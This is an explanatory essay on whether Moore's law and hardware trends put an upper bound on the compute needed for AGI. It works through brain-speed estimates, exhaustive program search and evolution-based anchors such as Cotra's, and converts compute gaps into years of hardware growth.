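# Does Moore's law bound the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence?

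## The argument from growing computing power

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Since the 1980s, a number of AI researchers have used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across nearly all kinds of cognitive work, will come within reach even without new ideas about how to build it. Computers keep getting cheaper, and if that continues for long enough, someone will eventually be able to build AGI by applying an enormous amount of computation to a method that is already known.

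The argument is appealing because hardware has improved fairly regularly for decades, whereas future insights can't be predicted from a trend. An argument that needs only hardware therefore seems to put a latest date on AGI. Whether it does depends on how much computation the brute-force method would need, which has to be estimated separately from hardware trends.

### Measuring computation, and naming the target

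Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, performs 10²² FLOP.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it does its job well. Training compute is the total computation this takes, measured in FLOP. The figures in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* include both pretraining, the long first stage, and later fine-tuning. Running the finished model is a continuing activity, so its compute is measured per second, in FLOP/s. Hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind is of little use without such a mind to run, and producing one may take far more computation than running it for a few hours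 or days.

Sources define AGI differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Such differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey reviewed in the RAND study, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Other forecasts concern transformative AI, whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Compute that suffices for a demanding target also suffices for any easier target it includes, so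 a generous bound can hold even if the definition is somewhat vague, but a tight bound may not.

### What Moore observed

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points in 1964. Each point was the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but crowded chips fail more often in manufacture, so at any given time the cheapest number is somewhere in between. That number was about 50 when Moore published the trend in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). It had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

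A decade later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", largely ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought this cleverness could contribute perhaps one more factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

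So the largest single contribution to Moore's law came from good ideas. This is compatible with the brute-force argument, which assumes only that people run out of ideas about AI, not about chip design. The industry also worked to meet Moore's forecast, which the Computer History Museum describes as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The engineer Carver Mead gave the forecast the name "Moore's law".

People now use the term "Moore's law" for at least three different quantities. Moore himself described the number of transistors on a chip, which grows 1.41 times a year if it doubles every two years. Price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, matters more to anyone planning a large computation. For AI chips it has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The compute used by the largest AI projects has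 grown much faster, about fivefold a year for language models since 2020, chiefly because the cost of a training run has been rising 3.5 times a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the fivefold rate therefore assumes that budgets will keep growing, which no property of the hardware guarantees.

### The argument in premises

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of the argument in work by Ray Solomonoff (1985), Vernor Vinge (1993) and Hans Moravec (1999). In their reconstruction, improving hardware will make processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within a few decades, and somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. In a blog post on the same talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that critics usually attack the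 software step. He said that having amazing hardware does not mean knowing how to program it, and reckoned that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. Chalmers (2010), one of those critics, argued in *The Singularity* that hardware extrapolation was a poor guide because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

The brute-force version tries to get round the objection by leaving no software to find:

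1. Some known method would produce AGI if given an amount of compute C, with no further insight.
2. Affordable compute will reach C by date T.
3. So AGI is feasible by T.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 now needs much more support. Its defender must name a method and give some reason to think it would reach AGI at a finite C. Many methods would not, presumably including ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching chatbot of the 1960s. In the online discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about forecasts of this kind, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA could compete with the language model GPT-3 however far anyone scaled them up. Mark Xu answered with a model in which adding compute helps each algorithm within a certain range, past which the returns fall off steeply.

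Moore's law bears only on premise 2, because it describes how fast the supply of computation grows. A given method would need the same number of operations to reach AGI whether transistor counts doubled every six months or every ten years. The law can therefore turn a bound on compute into a date, but the bound must come from elsewhere, for instance from an estimate of the computation that biological evolution performed.

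Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He takes the arrival of AGI to depend on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these can be extrapolated from a graph. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate terms for the compute that infrastructure can support and the compute that a capability requires, and takes the ratio of the first to the second at the moment when the software would otherwise reach AGI. Hardware delays AGI if the ratio is 0.75 but not if it is 8. The paper presents these ratios as assumptions for scenarios, and they could hardly be anything else while nobody knows how much compute AGI requires.

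In a reply under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Carl Shulman defended making compute central to forecasts. He pointed out that hardware has grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. Kosoy objected that holding labour constant is not the same as holding algorithms constant, since a steady number of researchers can still keep adding methods. This is a serious problem for estimating the most likely date of AGI, but less so for the brute-force argument, which deliberately assumes a fixed method and is meant only to give a date by which hardware alone would be enough.

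Even then, the conclusion is only about feasibility. People might not pay for the brute-force run as soon as it becomes affordable. Chalmers qualifies his own predictions with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and the same qualification applies here. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and how it affects society. T is at best the date when the capability first exists.

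### Kinds of bound

An upper bound on the computing power needed for AGI is an amount that would be enough, though less might also be enough. A lower bound is an amount below which AGI is impossible. The two kinds of bound need very different evidence.

One working method is enough to establish an upper bound on the computing power AGI needs. If the known methods capable of producing AGI would need amounts of computing power C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, then AGI requires no more than the smallest of these. Discovering another method can lower this minimum but never raise it, because people can still use the old methods. The brute-force argument can therefore ignore all future research in AI, which may show that the bound is higher than necessary but cannot make it false.

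A lower bound on the computing power needed for AGI must hold for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample refutes it. For example, someone might claim that AGI cannot arrive until computers match the brain's processing speed. Yudkowsky is confident that a builder who knew enough could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs, partly because chips can carry out long chains of sequential steps far faster than neurons can. If he is right, the brain's speed is not a lower bound. Nobody has yet found such a method, but that is weak evidence that nobody ever will.

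The same estimate can be treated as a bound or as a central estimate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimated the compute needed to train a single huge transformative model. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she values this single-run scenario mainly as an upper bound, but she also sees reasons to read it as a lower bound, and she ends up using it as her central estimate. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report calls the date from the single-model route a "soft upper bound" because the route is unusually brute-force. A reader who mistakes a central estimate for an upper bound will be too sure that AGI cannot come late, since a central estimate can be too low as well as too high.

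An upper bound on the compute needed for AGI is valid only if that much compute would be enough, however large the figure is. According to Kosoy, a figure drawn from biology meets this condition only if researchers can quickly find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have, and if evolution had no access to algorithms beyond their reach. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the evolutionary figure, the largest of Cotra's candidates, may vastly understate the compute needed. If so, her upper bound is invalid no matter how much chips improve.

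Every increase in C makes the premise about method easier to believe but the premise about hardware harder to satisfy. A usable bound must therefore rest on believable premises and be low enough for foreseeable hardware to reach.

Even if an amount of compute C is enough for artificial general intelligence, a forecaster who concludes that it will be feasible by date T must also know that affordable compute will grow at least at a certain rate. If growth slows down, C is still enough but becomes affordable later.

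### From compute to years

If affordable compute stands at C₀ today and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it stands at C₀ × gᵗ. Setting this equal to C and solving for t gives

years = log₁₀(C/C₀) / log₁₀(g)

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still missing, and the denominator is the number gained per year. C and C₀ must both be in FLOP for a training run, or both in FLOP/s for running a system.

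In a hypothetical case, a method needs 10³² FLOP, the largest affordable run today is 10²⁶ FLOP, and affordable compute doubles every year. The gap is six orders of magnitude, and each doubling closes log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.30 orders of magnitude, so the method becomes affordable in about 20 years. It would take about 40 years if compute doubled every two years, Moore's revised pace, and less than nine if it grew fivefold every year.

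Because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of C, even a large error in C changes it by relatively few years. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec dismiss an error of three orders of magnitude as just ten years of Moore's law, which is correct if compute doubles every year (it is 20 years if compute doubles every two). But if C is enormous, the bound might be valid and still too distant to be useful. If the only method anyone could vouch for needed 10⁶⁰ FLOP, the gap in the invented case would be 34 orders of magnitude, and annual doubling would need about 113 years to close it, supposing that anything could double for that long.

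The growth rate, g, needs to be chosen as carefully as C. Genewein and colleagues multiply the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get a single growth rate for "effective compute", which they put at about tenfold a year. With g = 10, the hypothetical gap closes in six years. But this rate includes better algorithms, so the calculation no longer covers the case in which nobody has another good idea.

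## Hardware as fast as a human brain

The oldest form of the argument compares computers with the human brain. The brain already has general intelligence, so a forecaster can estimate how fast it computes, extrapolate hardware speed to find when a computer will match it, and expect AGI soon afterwards.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based the best-known estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and on his account each one reports edges and movement in a small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

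10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that factor gave Moravec 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the estimate had been ten times higher. The extrapolation from retina to brain is also imprecise. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls earlier scaling up by the number of neurons instead of by size,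 and getting 10¹³ instructions per second.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when their computing hardware cost about $1,000, which, at the late-1990s pace of improvement, would happen in the 2020s.

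The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar date with a higher estimate of the brain's speed and a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and some other technology to take over. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

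In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower figure and calculated a higher one of roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (junctions between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. On his reading of Moore's law, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

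### Counting spikes, and other methods

The most thorough survey of such estimates is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge like it, but a better design might need far fewer.

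In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model the signals between brain cells. A neuron signals by firing an electrical spike, which travels to its synapses and affects the neurons on the other side. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He separately estimates that determining whether each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same total range. He thinks that learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical signals probably fit within this range too.

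Carlsmith's functional method, a generalisation of Moravec's, takes a part of the brain whose job computers can do and scales up the computing power they need to the whole brain. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in lighting, for instance. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

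The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an ideal computer that erases bits as ordinary computers do could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts. Matching the brain could take more than this, since the brain need not compute by anything resembling FLOP. A fourth method, which Carlsmith mentions only briefly, estimates the brain's speed from how much information its parts exchange. One such estimate is 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

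Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that this requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He also warns that the science is far from settled.

### Much more, or much less

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They start from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and add about five orders of magnitude. They add three for the complexity of real neurons, because in one experiment it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of a single cortical neuron. They add the other two for how often neurons compute. They argue that a neuron computes all the time, even when the result is that it doesn't fire, so counting only its spikes underestimates its computation, just as counting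 only the 1s in a file underestimates the file's size.

The argument from frequency slightly misrepresents Carlsmith's estimate, which counts the computation for firing decisions whether or not the neuron fires. He accepts that updating every synapse at short intervals, instead of only when a spike arrives, would give a higher total. He also discusses the single-neuron experiment and says it could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But the size of a network that imitates a neuron shows only that this much computation is enough to imitate it. A simpler model might imitate the neuron equally well, or the brain's abilities might not depend on every detail of the neuron's behaviour.

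Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, bases his case for a low figure on this last possibility. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them, transistor by transistor, which is orders of magnitude slower. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect emulator struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although rougher emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes expects that people who understand the brain's learning algorithms will write them directly for silicon, without simulating neurons. He therefore regards the brain's computation as an upper bound on the computation needed to run an AGI, and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative figure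 for it.

That is about the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card from 2023. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with such a card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. Memory may be the weakest part of his case. Moravec had allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes for the whole brain. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

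His estimate also applies only after people have known how to build such an AGI for about three years. His main source of doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with scale. Under the brute-force argument, they would do this. The brain's speed is an upper bound on the computing power needed by someone with algorithms as good as the brain's, but someone with worse algorithms might need far more.

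Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower than Byrnes's. In a remark Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if people eventually ran AGI on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Personal computers of 1995 ran about 3 × 10⁷ instructions per second, according to a passage by Moravec that Bostrom reproduces, so Yudkowsky's figure is about three million times lower than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286, which could address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he knows of no written argument for either claim. If Yudkowsky is right, the brain's computing power is still an upper bound on what AGI needs, but it is many orders of magnitude more than necessary.

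### Brains per chip and per data centre

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient unit for comparing these estimates with present hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give its speed as about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s under ideal conditions and 10¹⁵ in practice. The H100 is no longer the latest chip. By January 2026, Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from the newer B300, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

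Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* equates a planned 1.2 gigawatts at another site, in Abilene, Texas, with a million H100s. At that ratio, New Carlisle has the computing power of very roughly a million H100s, or 10²¹ FLOP/s in practice.

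The table counts each author's "instruction", "calculation" or "operation" as one FLOP, and supposes that there is enough memory.

| Estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | H100s per brain | Brains the largest data centre could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 million |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 100,000 |
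| Bostrom, higher figure | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 to 10 |

Even on the highest estimate in the table, a computer as fast as a brain already exists, though it may be expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated in 2023 that hardware as fast as they think necessary would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

### Does the software follow?

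Moravec expected software to arrive with the hardware because, he writes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), intelligent machines are "paced by the growth of computing power". He argued that AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second for decades because research budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. When speeds rose a hundredfold in the 1990s, machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

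His reasoning supports the software step of the argument that Shulman and Sandberg reconstructed in 2010, which gives programmers two decades to develop the software once brain-speed hardware is cheap. A version in *Why early singularities are softer* gives them 30 years from about 2040 and concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly produces better AI, will happen by 2070. Sandberg found the hardware forecast pretty plausible and the step from human-level AI to an explosion moderately plausible. In 1997, Bostrom had made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would reveal enough about the brain within 15 years. Forecasters had no trend from which to extrapolate these waiting times, as they had for hardware.

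Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that faster hardware makes AI better. According to Sandberg's post, the link was weak in many fields, though hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and the use of larger datasets. Better software often produced larger improvements. The number of people in computer science had also grown twentyfold since 1970 without a matching gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare inventions that must come in sequence, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last. If so, 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten.

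It is too early to tell whether the software step holds, because the waiting period starts when brain-speed hardware becomes cheap, and that date depends on which estimate is used. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, but it was very expensive. If the 2023 gaming card counts as cheap hardware of about the right speed, the two decades end in 2043. On the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the waiting period has not begun.

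Carlsmith points out that machine learning turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. More hardware can therefore produce better software directly, but only if there is enough for training, which takes much more computation than running the finished software. He cites an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

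### Early and late arrivals

Shulman and Sandberg mainly considered what happens if the software step fails. If hardware is the last obstacle, AGI arrives as soon as somebody can afford a fast enough machine. The first AGI then takes up nearly all the computing power its builders can buy, and further copies have to wait for more hardware. If software is the last obstacle, hardware keeps improving after it is fast enough. If that continues for 20 years, with the computation a dollar buys doubling every two years, the money that would once have paid for one AGI pays for about 1,000 when the software arrives, or for one that runs much faster. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang.

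From this he concludes that if AGI arrives early, change should be fairly gradual, at first no faster than hardware improves, and that if it arrives late, change should be sudden. He finds it hard to make a coherent case for an arrival that is both late and smooth. By Byrnes's figures, a large overhang already exists, since people around the world own machines that could run an AGI if anyone had the program.

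The contrast assumes that running the first AGI would strain its builders' hardware, but the computation needed for training makes that doubtful. Byrnes quotes an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that training an AGI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. A cluster that finished such a training run in one year could immediately run several hundred million copies. There would be plenty of hardware to run copies even if AGI arrived on the first day anyone could afford to train it.

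### Running a mind and finding one

The brain's speed bounds the computing power needed to run a mind whose design is known, but not the computing power needed to find that design. Carlsmith distinguishes the speed the best possible program would need from the speed needed by a program that training and engineering could actually produce. He estimates neither, and says the amounts of computing power he derives from the brain need only be big enough in principle.

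Researchers can have enough computing power to run a nervous system without knowing how to simulate it, as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists mapped the connections between them by 1986. At Carlsmith's most generous rate of 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, the worm's nervous system needs about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, less than a millionth of what an H100 does in practice. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, and in 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still counted the worm among AI's failures. Researchers had far more speed than they needed, but they did not know how strongly each connection acts or how it changes.

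Copying a human brain in enough detail would avoid the need to design a mind. The computing power required depends heavily on how much detail matters. In a 2008 study that Carlsmith cites, Sandberg and Bostrom gave estimates from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows single molecules. Attendees at a workshop on the subject mostly expected the requirement to be between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The copy would also require a brain scan and a good understanding of what the scan shows, which more computing power alone would not provide. Sandberg hoped that brain emulation would depend more on hardware than AI does, but he acknowledged that a lack of progress in neuroscience could hold it back.

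Without a design or a brain to copy, someone trying to build artificial general intelligence by brute force has to search for a program that works. The brain's speed gives at most a rough estimate of the computation needed to run one human-like candidate for one second. The computation needed for the whole search also depends on how many candidates the builder must try and how long each must run before the builder can evaluate it.

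## Blind search: trying every program and re-running evolution

The most literal kind of brute force needs no theory of intelligence. A computer program is a string of bits, so a builder could try every one-bit string, then every two-bit string, and so on, until one passes a test for general intelligence. If such a program exists, the builder will eventually find it.

### Trying every program

Many programs never stop running, so a builder who waited for each one to finish would soon get stuck. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a way round this, which researchers now call Levin search. It runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program of L bits gets about 1/2ᴸ of the total. If that program needs t steps to produce an answer and check it, the search as a whole takes about

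2ᴸ × t steps

AIXItl, a design by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, extends exhaustive search to an agent that repeatedly chooses actions to maximize its reward. It considers every program of up to L bits that takes at most t steps to choose an action. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. AIXItl keeps only the programs for which it has a proof that the estimates are never too high, and takes the action with the highest estimate among them. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within those limits that has such a proof. But each action takes about 2ᴸ × t steps. In the discussion of *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post arguing that AGI may be too hard to find by search, one participant complained that AIXItl beats the human brain only if one ignores a slowdown of 2 to the power of the length of a program that emulates a brain.

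Suppose, very generously, that some 300-bit program, the length of about 37 characters of text, had general intelligence, and that recognising it took a single operation. The search would take 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, operations. The largest data centre of November 2026, at roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, performs about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, which is nearly 62 orders of magnitude too few. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 410 years, and every further bit in the program would add another two. No hardware trend could last that long. By Landauer's principle, erasing just one bit per candidate at room temperature would use more energy than 10²⁵ Suns give off in their lifetimes.

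Nobody knows how long the shortest program for AGI is, but 300 bits is surely too few. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, though much of it has nothing to do with the brain. One participant in the same discussion said that the best general agent could be written in a few hundred lines of C code. Even that is tens of thousands of bits, and that agent was of Hutter's kind, which is infeasible to run despite its short code. Looking for a shorter program that runs for longer doesn't help, because the computation Levin search needs depends on both length and running time.

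2ᴸ × t is a very safe upper bound. It assumes only that some program has general intelligence, which follows if a computer can simulate a brain, and that the builder can recognise such a program. But it is useless for forecasting, because for any plausible L, Moore's law would never supply that much computing power.

Exhaustive search is so slow because it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. After it tries a program that almost works, it is no more likely to try a similar one. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that exhaustive search is the best possible method only if the good solutions are scattered among the bad ones without any pattern, and that this is hardly ever true of real problems.

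### Evolution as a search

Natural selection is also blind, in that nobody directs it, but it makes small changes to organisms that already survive and keeps the changes that help. This takes far fewer attempts than trying every possible genome. A genome of 6 billion bits has about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible forms. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that only 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, and he took this as evidence that evolution could not have worked by trying genomes at random.

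Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec had made a similar case since the 1970s, comparing AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. According to one, if a blind process could find intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it. This version implies nothing about computing power. It also depends on an optimism about engineers that evolution doesn't support, and anyone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

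The other version is the brute-force argument that if computers become fast enough to repeat the work that natural selection did, engineers can run an evolutionary algorithm and expect comparable results. Such an algorithm generates many variants of a design, scores each with a test called a fitness function, and makes new variants from the best. Predicting when this will be possible requires knowing how much work natural selection did.

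### A billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to re-run evolution by counting neurons. They leave out the evolution that came before nervous systems, since engineers who run their machines on electricity do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They also reason that an evolutionary algorithm usually uses most of its computing power on the fitness function, which here would have to simulate brains as they develop and learn.

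The neuron count starts with insects, which make up most of the weight of land animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans add little to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons among them.

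The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and models that treat groups of neurons as a unit take 100 to 1,000 times less. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes about 1.2 million. Models that also divide the cell into many compartments take another 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The range is therefore from about 1 to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Finally, Shulman and Bostrom squeeze a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, which multiplies the required speed by 10⁹:

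10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

They report 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure agrees with their factors, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. Getting 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, so they may have subtracted the reduction for the least computationally demanding models twice.

The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, a machine fast enough for the simplest neuron models would arrive after about 121 years (18 × 6.7), and one fast enough for the most detailed models after about 188. They concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The corrected lower figure of 18 orders of magnitude supports that conclusion, but with their printed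 figure of 15, a century would very nearly be enough, since the gap would take just over 100 years to close.

Re-running evolution is limited by the order of events as well as by speed in FLOP/s. Each generation descends from the survivors of the one before, so adding processors lets a builder simulate more animals at once but does not produce the next generation any sooner. If a neuron model advances in one-millisecond steps, simulating a billion years takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ consecutive steps. A processor that finished one step per cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock would still need more than 300 years. A model with coarser time steps would avoid this delay, but the builder would have to believe that it is good enough.

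### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known version of the estimate is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Her largest biological estimate of training compute, which she calls the evolution anchor, is the computation done in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

She puts the first neurons at about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation going on at any moment she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and she allows each 10,000 FLOP/s, which makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, come to slightly less, and for most of history there were far fewer of them. So

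10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give a speed. A machine running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, so their corrected lower figure is very close to Cotra's. This agreement is less reassuring because both figures rely on the least computationally demanding model of neurons. Carlsmith's highest rate, a million FLOP/s for each of a worm's 302 neurons, would raise Cotra's total to about 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

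Cotra does not think that AI will need 10⁴¹ FLOP. This anchor is based on the assumption that human methods are hardly better than natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells, and she gives it a weight of only 10% in her forecast. She uses it mainly as a probable upper bound. She thinks there is about a 90% chance that the methods of 2020 could produce transformative AI with this much computation or less. She considers 75% defensible but does not see how anyone could justify 50% or lower. At roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, the largest data centre would take about 3 trillion years to perform that many operations.

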